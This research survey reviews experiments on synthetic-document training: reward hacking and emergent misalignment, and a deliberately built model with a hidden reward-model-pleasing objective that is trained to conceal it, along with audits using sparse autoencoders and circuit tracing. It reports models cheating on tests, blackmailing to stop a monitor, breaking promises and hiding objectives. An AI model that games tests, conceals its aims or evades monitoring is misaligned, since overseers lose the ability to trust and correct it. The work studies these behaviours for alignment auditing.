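Models that learn to reward hack can become *emergently misaligned*, meaning that they also start to behave badly in unrelated situations, for instance by helping malicious users. *Inoculation prompting* largely prevents this by using a prompt during training that presents the hacking as acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether training a model beforehand on documents with the same message could counteract its much older association between reward hacking and bad behavior.

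In one experiment, researchers generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, on the grounds that it helps developers find and fix flaws. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on an equal mix of these and ordinary pretraining documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran.

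The model met the usual measures of believing the documents' claim. It endorsed the claim when asked directly, relied on it in related tasks and held to it under hostile prompts and in debate more than the original model did. It also judged its own cheating more favorably. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its four training runs had average misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across ten measures, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. Inoculation prompts kept the original model about as well behaved as one that had never learned to cheat.

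One of the ten measures complicates this comparison. It tests whether the model will use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and training on the documents alone raised that score from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons that Jose and Stastny do not fully understand. Without that measure, the result is less extreme but in the same direction. Learning to cheat raised the original model's score from 0.265 to 0.298 and the document-trained model's from 0.298 to 0.432, about four times the increase.

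Jose and Stastny's explanation is that documents can add an association but don't easily override one. Pretraining presumably taught the model to associate reward hacking with bad character, and the documents' 200 million tokens are few compared with the trillions in pretraining. To test this, they wrote roughly 19,000 documents claiming that models that reward hack also prefer consequentialist ethics (judging acts by their outcomes), a link the original model did not have. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model gave clearly more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had that effect alone.

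This is good evidence that documents can shape what later training does, and it makes a general failure to retrieve them less likely. It is weaker evidence that the age of the association is what matters, because the two sets of documents also differ in other ways. The consequentialism documents directly state what sort of model cheats. The sample document that Jose and Stastny print from the other set praises AI systems that find loopholes *and report them to their developers*. The cheating in their experiment was getting past the tests without reporting it, so a model could agree with the whole document and still classify its own cheating as bad.

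One of the prompts asks the model to cheat whenever it can, explains that this helps the developers, and calls it aligned behavior in this case. The model saw this prompt with every problem, while the document-trained model had to make the connection itself. The documents had a broadly similar message, but the prompt was more specific and much harder to miss. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the particular hacks might have worked better, and they tested only one model, with LoRA. They also suspect that their documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment, which would explain why the documents made the model worse instead of just failing to protect it.

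Nearly every run trained on the documents was cheating within 10 to 15 steps, faster and more reliably than the original model. The description therefore affected what the model said and how readily it cheated, but it did not have the intended effect on how cheating changed the model.

### Learning to carry out a description

Sometimes a model may recall a description, have every reason to follow it, and still not know how to turn it into behavior. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, studied this with small Python functions, each under an invented name. Given the code $s$ for a function, a prompt $c_s$ that refers to it, an input $x$ and the correct output $y$, they distinguish two training losses:

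$$L_{\text{describe}} = -\log p(s \mid c_s), \qquad L_{\text{execute}} = -\log p(y \mid c_s, x).$$

Training a model on a function's code lowers its loss on that code. That objective does not require its loss on the function's outputs to fall, and when Cook and colleagues trained models on code alone, the models hardly learned to compute the functions.

Training worked when it first taught the model to connect code with the results of running it. In stage one, the model saw the code for 100 functions together with worked examples of running them. In stage two, it saw only the code for 100 new functions. Qwen3-14B then computed the new functions correctly 37% of the time, while either stage alone produced little or no such ability. Cook and colleagues suggest that, after stage one, a training step on a function's code also changes the weights in a way that helps the model run it. This is the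 same idea as the gradient agreement that Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured for reliable sources. It also fits Berglund and colleagues' finding that descriptions worked better once the model had seen a few chatbots with both a description and examples.

After stage one, reading the code for one function was worth up to 100 demonstrations of it. That figure leaves out the examples used in stage one, which were 30 for each of 100 functions, or 3,000 in all. If the code for each new function replaces 100 demonstrations, it takes about 30 new functions to save as many examples as stage one used. Without stage one, a description should replace far fewer demonstrations.

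The reverse order also worked: a model that first read the code for all the functions and then practiced on only some of them could also run others it had never practiced. Reinforcement learning produced this ability faster than training on worked examples, which at first led the model to memorize the examples. On real programming-contest problems, however, reading the code first gave no clear advantage over practice alone. Code generally taught the functions better than prose did, though the difference was smaller in larger models. As with the fictional chatbots, the method needed varied wording around each description. Even the best results were worse than what the same models achieved with the code in the prompt.

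Cook and colleagues trained GPT-4o on cipher examples that overrepresented certain letter shifts, as the web does, and its accuracy fell on the others. Training it on the cipher's code instead made its accuracy more even across shifts, and training on both gave the best results. A description can therefore correct a bias that comes from demonstrations, at least when the description is precise and the model already knows how to follow descriptions of that kind. The statements in Meinke and Evans's experiment met neither condition, and they barely moved the chatbot away from the refusals in its demonstrations.

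### What written reasoning changes

Many of these models can write notes before they answer. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, models ran the functions more accurately when they could write out the intermediate steps. The larger models could sometimes give the answer directly, and models of all sizes learned to produce sentences under invented grammars without notes. Models can therefore carry out a description without notes, but with notes they can write out steps that they would otherwise have to do internally. When a task combined two functions learned separately, only GPT-4o had any success without notes.

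The model can also recall the description in its notes, and the late o3 checkpoint did so more often than the early one. On ten coding tasks set in ethically loaded situations, among the longest fifth of the reasoning traces, the early checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims in about 1% of cases and the late one in about 11%. More frequent recall could therefore explain some of the growing pull toward the grader. To check, Højmark and colleagues kept only responses whose notes recalled a preference correctly. The pull still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each authority they set against the grader. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on any of the ten tasks, so this control rests on very little data.

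On four other sets of coding tasks, the models' notes mentioned the grader's preferences far more than any other authority's, even though the models could usually state the others' preferences when asked. This makes it hard to separate retrieval from motive. A model motivated to get high grades may recall the grader's preferences more readily, in which case its failure to retrieve another description partly reflects a lack of motive to use it.

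A model can fail to act on a description even when the description is in the prompt. When Højmark and colleagues stated the authorities' preferences next to the coding task, the models often wrote the code without considering them, unless a further instruction told them to think the preferences through. Because the preferences were in the prompt, a failure to recall them can't explain this result. Prompts also have a drawback, since a capable model may interpret an explicit conflict between authorities as a test and answer accordingly. When measured with prompts, the models' tendency to favor the grader did not grow between the early and late checkpoints.

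A model can also recall a description in writing and still not follow it. In one response, the late o3 checkpoint recalled from its training documents that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that the honest course was to admit it could not finish the task, noted that the unit tests would then fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript by hand, so we can't tell from it how often this happens, but the failure clearly did not come from retrieval.

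## Removing training stages: a model taught about reward-model biases

Later training might give a model a reason to act on a description that it can recall but has had no reason to act on. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model many descriptions, trained it to act on most of them, and checked whether it started acting on the rest. They then repeated the training with individual stages left out. Their main aim was to build a model with a secret objective that other teams could practice uncovering. The objective was *RM-sycophancy*, which means doing whatever the model believes reward models (RMs) score highly, even when users would not want it.

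### Building the model

The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished chat model, and wrote a universe context about a fictional University of Oxford study. In the story, the Oxford team examines over 500 reward models and finds that they share 52 systematic errors, or *RM biases*. For example, the reward models give recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. They also give Python code higher scores for variable names like `totalSum`, although Python programmers normally write `total_sum`. Users in the story dislike the results.

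Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned this context into 522,670 documents, and Haiku trained on them once. The average probability it gave to the right answer on multiple-choice questions about the study rose from 42% to 90%. The finished model could list all 52 biases when asked about the study.

The researchers held out five biases from the later training. According to the documents, reward models favor:

- Spanish replies that contain a color word
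- Chinese replies that compliment the user
- poems followed by a rhyme about writing the poem
- discussions of law that end by telling the user to call 911 if they have witnessed a crime
- discussions of the environment that leave out climate change

The later training rewarded the other 47 biases in two stages. The first was *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model on example replies. To produce these, the researchers instructed a document-trained model to maximize its reward-model score and let it plan each reply in a hidden scratchpad. One plan, for a short Python program, included a note to name variables in the style that reward models score highly. The researchers then deleted the instruction and the plan, which left an ordinary question with a biased reply. They also removed examples where a held-out bias could have applied, which left 74,177 examples.

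The second stage was 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.6 Sonnet checked each reply for the 47 biases, and the reward was higher when it found them, as if a reward model had these biases. Replies that mentioned reward-model biases lost many points. A quarter of the prompts were attempts to extract a confession, so this stage also taught the model to hide its objective.

### Results by stage

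For each bias, Marks and colleagues measured

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{episodes where the bias is applied}}{\text{episodes where the bias could be applied}}.$$

For the chocolate bias, this is the share of replies with a recipe in which the recipe includes chocolate. The rate is above zero even for the original model, since some recipes call for chocolate anyway. The averages, with margins of 2 to 4 points, were:

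| Stage | 47 rewarded biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

After training on the documents alone, the model knew about the biases but exploited them about as often as before. The later training made it exploit both the rewarded and the held-out biases more often. The increase was larger for the held-out biases, but this difference means little because five biases are a small sample and some are much easier to apply than others.

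The rates stayed flat after document training partly for a technical reason. A short tag preceded each document, as in Slocum and colleagues' method, and chats with users do not contain the tag. Marks and colleagues attribute the flat rates to this difference, and the rates did rise when they trained without the tag. So the documents alone could change behavior somewhat, but the tag suppressed that effect.

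A second test used biases that the model had never seen in training. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered reward-model bias, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain code blocks or the word "riveting". The user then asked about a different article. A model that had learned to seek high reward-model scores in general might add a pointless code block to its answer, while a model that had learned only 47 particular habits would have no reason to.

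A model that had simply become more suggestible might also add the code block. The researchers therefore ran the same test with articles that attributed the preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English, and subtracted the average rate for these four groups:

$$s = r_{\text{RM}} - \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{math}} + r_{\text{phys}} + r_{\text{review}} + r_{\text{learner}}\right).$$

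A model that follows everyone's preferences equally scores zero. The original Haiku and the document-trained version both scored near zero, and the score rose during the later training.

### Leaving out a stage

To find out whether the documents mattered, Marks and colleagues gave the original Haiku the same later training without them. Together with the main run, this gives four exploitation rates for the held-out biases:

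| | No later training | Both later stages |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17% | 20% |
| Documents | 20% | 45% |

The later training added 25 points for a model that had been trained on the documents and 3 points for one that had not. The difference, $(45 - 20) - (20 - 17) = 22$ points, depends on both the documents and the later training. Jose and Stastny's experiment with consequentialist ethics had the same pattern.

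The result did not depend on which biases were held out. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other sets of five held-out biases, which did not overlap with each other. The rates of the held-out biases again rose in models trained on the documents and fell in models trained without them.

Leaks in the training examples are a more serious concern. In a manual check, the researchers found a few examples that applied held-out biases despite the filter. If these leaks were enough by themselves, the model trained without the documents would have improved more. But that model also learned the *rewarded* biases less well, so perhaps the documents just made it easier to learn from examples, including the leaked ones.

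Marks and colleagues therefore skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight from the documents to reinforcement learning. The held-out rate still rose, so the leaked examples were not necessary. To get this result, they had to leave out the document tag, because with it the model applied the biases too rarely for reinforcement learning to reward them. They also dropped the secrecy training and stopped after 75 steps. When they removed the documents as well, the model learned even the rewarded biases poorly. The documents evidently help partly by making the behavior common enough for reward to strengthen it, as the Pangolin documents did in the film-review experiment.

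Reinforcement learning could also have reinforced held-out biases, because the researchers did not filter its replies for them. Suppose a reply about French law mentions France's population, a rewarded bias, and then urges the user to call 911, a held-out one. The reward for the first bias strengthens the whole reply, including the second. This can raise the rate of the held-out bias much only if the two already tend to occur together. Most documents focus on one bias, so Marks and colleagues doubt that the model linked the biases merely because it read about them together. They think it more likely that the model associates both with pleasing reward models.

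### Content and disposition

The simplest interpretation of these results is that the documents taught the model what reward models like, and later training gave it the disposition to act on that knowledge. The way the researchers made their examples supports this. Before any later training, they could get a document-trained model to use what it had read by telling it to maximize the reward-model score and giving it room to plan. The instruction temporarily produced the disposition that later training made permanent. Supervised fine-tuning also removed the need for a written plan, since its examples contained none.

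The model's explanations support the same conclusion. When asked after supervised fine-tuning why it sometimes wrote Python names in the unusual style, it cited RM biases in 23% of its answers. The researchers had filtered such admissions out of the examples, so the model must have connected the habit with the documents itself. However, a question about odd variable names could lead the model to mention the Oxford study even if the study did not affect its choice of names.

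*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) discusses two rival explanations for this kind of result. A model told that graders like a coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. Or the documents may make the style more prominent to the model. The first explanation is less plausible for Haiku because its documents repeatedly present the biases as unwanted by users. The second does not easily explain why the rate of held-out biases rose most during training that never targeted them, though training on similar habits could have made them more prominent too.

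Højmark and colleagues' contests between the grader and another authority address both problems. During o3's reinforcement learning, the pull toward the grader grew, while the results of contests between other authorities changed comparatively little, which is good evidence that later training can strengthen a disposition toward graders in particular. Marks and colleagues' ablations do not include a comparable control for the held-out biases, such as a model trained on documents that attribute the same 52 preferences to mathematicians. If that model also generalized to the held-out preferences, the explanation would not depend on reward models.

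Another possibility is that Haiku learned what kind of AI system it is. The documents describe how AI systems behave as well as how reward models are biased. One reports that AI coding assistants keep suggesting the unusual variable names, and the universe context explains that language models can learn to exploit reward-model errors. Marks and colleagues say a significant limitation of their work is that the documents openly discussed the objective they wanted the model to acquire. Later training might then have shown Haiku that it is one of the AI systems in the documents, and Haiku could have picked up the other described habits as part of that character. This could happen without any tendency to please reward models.

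Hu and colleagues' results fit this possibility, since their documents about Claude's conduct changed behavior without any later training. But their models had only been pretrained, while Haiku had already been through chat training, so the two experiments differ in more than the subject of their documents.

The test with new articles is the best evidence that Haiku learned something about reward models in general. The new bias appears in no training document, so the model cannot be copying an AI habit it read about earlier. But the score also rose, though by less on average, in the model that never saw the documents. Marks and colleagues do not know why, and suggest that heavy training may have degraded the model's answers. This would not explain why it followed reward models more than mathematicians.

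The held-out results meet one of the conditions for a dormant association, since the same later training had little effect without the documents. The other condition involves later training on habits that the documents never mention, and it was not tested here. If that training raised the held-out rate just as much, then training on any odd habits would be enough to bring out the described ones, and the model would not need to recognize the trained habits as ones that reward models score highly.

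### The replication on Llama

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger open model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same documents without the tag and trained with LoRA. In place of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, they used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred replies were those that exploited the most biases. A second round of DPO taught the model to conceal its objective.

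The first round of DPO raised exploitation of both the rewarded and the held-out biases, and the concealment training left both at about the same level. These rates are not comparable with Haiku's, which come from ordinary chat questions. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each bias they tested, designed to make the bias look obviously out of place. For example, one prompt for the chocolate bias asks what goes into a proper martini.

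Supervised fine-tuning gave a different result. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama on just the better replies, it exploited the rewarded biases more but the held-out ones *less* than after the documents alone. They suspect a flaw in their filter. If the filter overlooks an example in which a held-out bias could have applied but did not, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to pass up the opportunity. DPO depends on the difference

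$$\log p(\text{better reply}) - \log p(\text{worse reply}),$$

so if both replies pass up the same opportunity, the effect largely cancels. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and it leaves open why Haiku's held-out rate rose from 20% to 34% during supervised fine-tuning with a similar filter. At the least, training a model to act on some descriptions does not reliably make it act on the others.

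The replication was also weaker on new biases announced in the prompt. Haiku's preference for following reward models over the other groups grew by 11 percentage points during its training. Llama's grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Llama may have learned to follow the biases on the Oxford list without learning to do whatever reward models like. Either kind of learning would raise the held-out rate, because the held-out biases are on the list too.

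A test by Hoffend, an independent researcher, also found no special treatment of reward models. Hoffend told the Llama model in *When Are Concealment Features Learned?* that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred some feature of an answer, such as bullet points. The answers had the feature 80.0% of the time for both reward models and peer reviewers, and 78.4% of the time for general readers. This is weak evidence, because the automatic check for bullet points also accepted any answer with more than three line breaks, and the test didn't include answers to the same questions without a stated preference for comparison. A stated preference in the prompt also works much like an instruction, which a helpful model would follow whoever it came from.

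*Introspection Adapters* (2026) used an introspection adapter on the Llama model. The adapter is a small add-on that gets models to describe behaviors they have acquired. In answer to 100 general questions, the model described 16 of the 52 behaviors, including one that no later training had directly taught it. It never described trying to raise its reward-model score. Llama may have learned a collection of habits with no common aim, or the adapter may have failed to reveal the aim, because Llama's last round of training had taught it to deny having that aim and the adapter had been trained only on models with a single behavior to report.

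## Feature dictionaries: reward-model-bias features found in audits

Haiku's chocolate recipes, rhymes about rhyming and Chinese compliments might have a common cause inside the model, or they might be separate habits learned from the same documents. Researchers can use SAEs to look for a common cause. The first evidence came from a blind audit, in which Marks and colleagues asked four teams of researchers who knew nothing about the finished model's hidden objective to find out what was wrong with it.

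Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found that the model was exploiting biases it had read about. On one team, a single researcher found an SAE feature for reward-model biases within 90 minutes. Another team found one after 31 hours of combined work. The third team worked without SAEs and found the documents in 10 hours by searching the training data. A fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, failed after more than 70 hours. SAEs were therefore not necessary, and four teams of different sizes are too few for a fair comparison of methods. The features are still evidence about the model, regardless of how much they helped the auditors.

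### Building and querying the dictionary

After the audit, Marks and colleagues ran Haiku on a sample of pretraining data containing 4.5 million text sequences, recorded its activations at a middle layer, and trained an SAE with 1 million features on those activations. One in 10,000 sequences, or about 450, consisted of synthetic documents about RM biases, and the rest were ordinary text. Nobody specifies which concepts the SAE should include, so a feature for RM biases appears only if it helps to reconstruct the activations.

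Chats made up about 3% of the training data for the SAEs that the teams used during the audit. Leaving the chats out produced better features for RM biases, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that even a few chats cause the SAE to merge different aspects of the assistant into one general "Assistant" feature. An SAE's features evidently depend on its training text as well as on the model.

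To query the dictionary, a researcher runs a prompt through the model, ranks the features by their activity at one token or summed over all tokens, and reads the training texts that most activate the top features. The fastest auditor used the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and ranked the features at the final period. This was an unlucky choice, and the auditor had to go through almost 200 features to reach one for RM biases. In the SAE trained after the audit, an RM-bias feature ranks 6th at the word "behaviors" in the same sentence, and 37th when activity is summed over the whole sentence.

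### Where the features are active

The documents about RM biases activate these features more than any other training texts do, which is how the features got their label. Like those documents, the auditor's sentence is about AI systems that behave oddly, so chat replies that carry out a bias without mentioning AI are more informative. The feature from the previous example ranks 18th on a reply saying that wedding rings are often made of gold "(atomic number 79)", and 51st on a short poem followed by a rhyme about writing the poem. These replies have little in common except that the documents describe both habits. The rhyme is also a held-out bias, so the later training was not supposed to contain examples of it.

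Some of these features are active even before a reply begins. In a chat, a special Assistant token marks the start of the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues gave the model 100 ordinary queries and found 83 features that were active on this token more than 90% of the time. Two of them were RM-bias features, active 96% and 91% of the time.

The assistant-character account predicts this, but a constant shift toward the topic could produce the same readings. Checking whether the features are equally active on text with no assistant in it could tell the two apart. The result also comes only from the finished model, so it can't show whether the documents or the later training made the features active there.

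Marks and colleagues noticed an RM-bias feature on the Assistant token before they came up with the idea that this token stores information about the assistant, so the result does not confirm a prediction. Also, this SAE's training text left out the chats, so it probably contained few or no Assistant tokens, which makes the SAE's readings on them less dependable.

### Steering one feature at a time

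To test whether the features affect the output, Marks and colleagues changed one feature at a time and measured the probability of the biased part of a reply. For a prompt $P$, a biased completion $C$ and a feature with normal activity $f$, the steering effect is

$$SE_\alpha = \log p\big(C \mid P,\ f \to (1+\alpha)f\big) - \log p\big(C \mid P,\ f \to (1-\alpha)f\big).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this compares doubling the feature with removing it. With $\alpha = 4$, it compares five times the feature's normal activity with minus three times. A positive value means the feature makes the biased text more likely. The researchers kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place so that only the chosen feature changed.

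The table shows the highest rank any RM-bias feature reached for each of six biased replies. The steering columns use $\alpha = 4$, and a dash means no RM-bias feature was in the top 100.

| Biased reply | Training on the bias | Rank by total activity | Rank by size of steering effect | Rank by signed steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives gold's atomic number | Rewarded | 18 | 63 | – |
| Puts chocolate in an omelette | Rewarded | 18 | 5 | 3 |
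| Uses an exclamation point in Portuguese | Rewarded | 40 | 16 | – |
| Adds a rhyme about writing the poem | Held out | 51 | 8 | 7 |
| Uses color words in Spanish | Held out | 62 | 30 | 17 |
| Compliments the user in Chinese | Held out | 27 | 3 | – |

An RM-bias feature ranked near the top by size of effect for every reply, including the three that show held-out biases. These ranks are a little less impressive than they look, because multiplying an inactive feature by any number leaves it at zero. Only features that are active somewhere in the text can have an effect, and there are far fewer than a million of those.

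The signs of the effects are harder to explain. In three of the six replies, the RM-bias feature had a large negative effect, so strengthening it made the biased text less likely. The Chinese compliment is the clearest case, because the feature ranked third by the size of its effect and would have ranked third or higher by signed effect if that effect had been positive.

Large interventions may account for some of this. SAE features normally have zero or positive activity, so setting one to minus three times its normal value puts the model in a state it would not otherwise reach. But large interventions can't explain all of it, because an RM-bias feature also had a large negative effect on the Chinese compliment at $\alpha = 1$. Perhaps strengthening the feature makes the model more inclined to write *about* biases, as the documents do, and less inclined to carry one out. Nobody has tested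 this, and Marks and colleagues say they do not understand the cause.

They also chose to ignore the sign and use a large $\alpha$ only after seeing which settings worked. At $\alpha = 1$, ranking by size put an RM-bias feature in the top 100 for only three of the six replies. The test is therefore good evidence that these features affect biased replies, but weak evidence of how they do so. Attribution graphs are better suited to showing how, because they follow a feature's influence through other features.

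Even so, steering helps an auditor trace a behavior back to training text. Steering links the behavior to a feature, and the auditor can then read the training texts that activate the feature most. For the feature that affects the chocolate in the omelette, those texts are about the Oxford study. The link to the documents is weaker than the link to the behavior, because a text can activate a feature without having helped to create it. A new article about RM biases would presumably activate the feature too, although the model never trained on it. For Haiku, the experiment that left out the documents provides the missing evidence that they contributed, since without them the held-out biases hardly increased.

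### Does the feature only track the topic?

Marks and colleagues at first took the 90-minute discovery as a case of an SAE revealing the model's hidden knowledge. They then tried a much simpler method, searching the training data for texts close in meaning to the auditor's sentence. For this they used a small embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A document about RM biases ranked 20th in the results.

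This search has no access to Haiku, so it can't show what Haiku has learned. It finds the documents because they resemble the query, and the SAE feature may have been active for the same reason. In that case, the feature would show only that Haiku can recognize text about misbehaving AI, which the original model could presumably do too. The result also weakens the practical case for SAEs, since an auditor could have found the documents without one, and with less effort.

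The search also worked for some descriptions of biases. The query "Always writing numbers with decimal places" returned a synthetic document as the first result, and "Recommending popular movies" returned one as the 32nd. Queries about the rhyme bias failed.

However, the search usually failed when the query was a demonstration of a bias, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette, because such a recipe resembles other recipes more than it resembles an article about reward models. Reward-model-bias features were active on these demonstrations, and also on the Assistant token alone, which gave the search nothing to match. Marks and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders seem to reveal hidden knowledge, at least in these cases.

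The demonstrations support this reply better than the Assistant token does. The token signals the presence of an AI assistant, which is a topic of the documents, so a feature that tracked only the topic might also be active there. It is much harder to explain why such a feature would be active on both an atomic number and a rhyme about a poem. Still, Haiku may detect similarities that a small embedding model misses. Running the same SAE on the original Haiku, which was not trained on the documents, would be a useful control. If the feature were just as active on the omelette recipe there, the objection would stand.

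Later work further supports the idea that the model's activations contain the hidden information. AI agents can repeat an audit without remembering the answer, unlike human teams. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent solved the same audit 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to success. These rates may be too high because the developers had also used this audit to improve their agents.

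Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, address the objection more directly. Their tool consists of two language models. One, the verbalizer $V$, describes an activation $h$ in words, and the other, the reconstructor $R$, turns the description back into an activation. Training them together minimizes the average of

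$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2,$$

so the description has to carry information about the activation. Agents with this tool found the root cause of Haiku's behavior more often than agents with the alternatives. They could succeed without access to the synthetic documents, which were also absent from the tool's own training data. A search of the training data could not have produced that result, because there were no documents to find.

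Both parts of the tool start as copies of the model under study. If that model is the Haiku trained on the documents, the verbalizer could mention the Oxford study only because of that training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the verbalizer's descriptions often contain false details, although the general theme is usually right.

### Evidence from a dictionary that never saw the documents

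The RM-bias features in Haiku come from SAEs trained partly on the synthetic documents, so the dictionaries may contain these features only because the documents were in their training data. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem in their Llama replication by using a public SAE that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama, without any of the documents. They summed each feature's activity on the Assistant token across the prompts used for later training and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

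One of these, feature 30277, was active where the model applied a bias in a reply, such as on a country's population in parentheses, an unnecessary decimal place, a movie recommendation or a call to vote. It was also active in the training documents, on mentions of the Oxford study and descriptions of the biases. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and to some text about machine learning, so training seems to have given an existing direction a new use.

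The feature's old meaning might explain some of this activity, since decimal places are common in technical writing, but not its activity on calls to vote. Sheshadri and colleagues infer that the model learned a common mechanism for these habits and linked it to what it had read. The link is plausible, but the common mechanism is less certain because they picked one interesting feature from 20 and observed where it was active, which doesn't show that it causes any of the habits.

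The same public SAE was less helpful in a broader test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) built 56 models from Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behavior and half on example conversations. Access to the SAE made little difference overall to how well an AI agent could identify the behaviors.

The SAE helped most with a model trained on documents saying that it is skeptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 attempts without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it. On a set of general questions, the SAE showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The features indicated the subject of the behavior, but the agent still had to ask questions to discover the model's attitude. With another model, which cheats on programming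 tests, the SAE showed features for programming-contest problems, but the agent did not work out what they meant.

### Concealment features across training stages

The Llama replication also has public checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers can see when a feature's behavior changes. Hoffend did this for features related to concealment. The first step, in *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, was to compare 3,573 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair answer the same prompt, but one hides the model's objective and the other admits it. Hoffend ran each reply through the finished model without the prompt, averaged the activations over the reply, and used the Goodfire SAE to convert the average into features.

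The post reports that 43 of 65,536 features were more active on the concealing replies after a strict correction for multiple testing. That count may be wrong, because the correction requires a p-value below about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$ and one of the five features listed as passing has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The averaging is another weakness, because the SAE was trained on activations from single tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a more suitable method, which trains the SAE on averages over whole turns.

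In a follow-up, Hoffend measured four of the features at each stage. The table gives the average activity on concealing replies minus the average on confessing ones, with the original Llama's figures from the earlier post:

| Feature | Original Llama | After the documents | After training to exploit biases | After training to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
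| 53054 | 0.020 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| 6725 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 57634 | 0.028 | −0.017 | −0.037 | 0.017 |

Hoffend concludes that features for deflecting questions appear only after the model has been trained to conceal its objective. Feature 6725, which tends to be active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", fits this conclusion, but feature 53054, which tends to be active when a reply praises the question and then changes the subject, does not. The original Llama had no objective to hide, yet it already showed half of the final difference in feature 53054's activity. Every checkpoint processed the same replies, so a feature for polite evasion could be more active on polite evasions in any model. It is unclear why the difference would disappear after training on the documents and then return.

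Feature 33404 is the most relevant to the effect of descriptions. It showed no difference between confessing and concealing replies in the original Llama, and its largest difference after training on the documents alone, before any training to exploit biases or hide them. Hoffend interprets this as a crude signal to hide something. The documents do give a reason to hide such flaws, since they say that reward models penalize replies that admit to them. But only the confessing replies discuss reward-model biases, so the feature may only reflect a change in how the model processes text about those biases. The differences are also small, and Hoffend did not steer any of the features to test whether they affect the model's output.

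## Circuit tracing: from bias features to a biased answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew attribution graphs for three biased replies from the same Haiku model, after it had finished training on the 47 rewarded biases. They then suppressed the features for reward-model biases to see whether the replies changed.

### A dictionary built without chats

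An SAE rebuilds the activations at one layer, so it can't show how the model gets from one layer to the next. A *transcoder* copies a step of the computation instead. It takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, by way of sparse features. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $f^{(k)}$ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer $k$, and $D^{k\to\ell}$ holds the directions they write at layer $\ell$, the predicted output is

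$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k \le \ell} D^{k\to\ell} f^{(k)}.$$

The prediction is never exact. A *local* replacement model, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, adds the missing part $y^{(\ell)} - \hat{y}^{(\ell)}$ back in, so that its MLP outputs match the real model's on the prompt under study. Researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. Feature $s$ then affects a later feature $t$ in proportion to its own strength,

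$$A_{s\to t} = f_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

and these products are the arrows in the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on only pretraining-style text. That text included the documents about the fictional Oxford study, but no chats or examples of biased replies. One of the features was active almost only where a text mentioned the study or its biases.

Leaving Haiku's chats out of the transcoder's training data makes the later results more convincing. A transcoder trained on those chats might have learned a single feature for both biased replies and articles about them. The feature's activity in a chat would then partly reflect how the researchers had built the transcoder. This transcoder learned the feature from the articles alone, so if the feature is active in a chat, Haiku's activations there must resemble its activations on text about the Oxford study.

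The choice also has a drawback, because chats are unfamiliar input for this transcoder. Where no feature fits, it uses the nearest ones. Features for articles about misbehaving AI may be active at the start of an assistant's turn only because they are the nearest match. The graphs do contain separate features for the chat format and for AI, so better matches were available. Running the transcoder on the original Haiku, which was not trained on the documents, would still have been a good check, but Lindsey and colleagues report no such test.

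### Active in chats and almost nowhere else

The researchers presented 100 short questions and statements with and without the labels "Human" before the text and "Assistant" after it. The main feature was active on all 100 with the labels and on one without them. That one was a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and poems are the subject of one of the biases.

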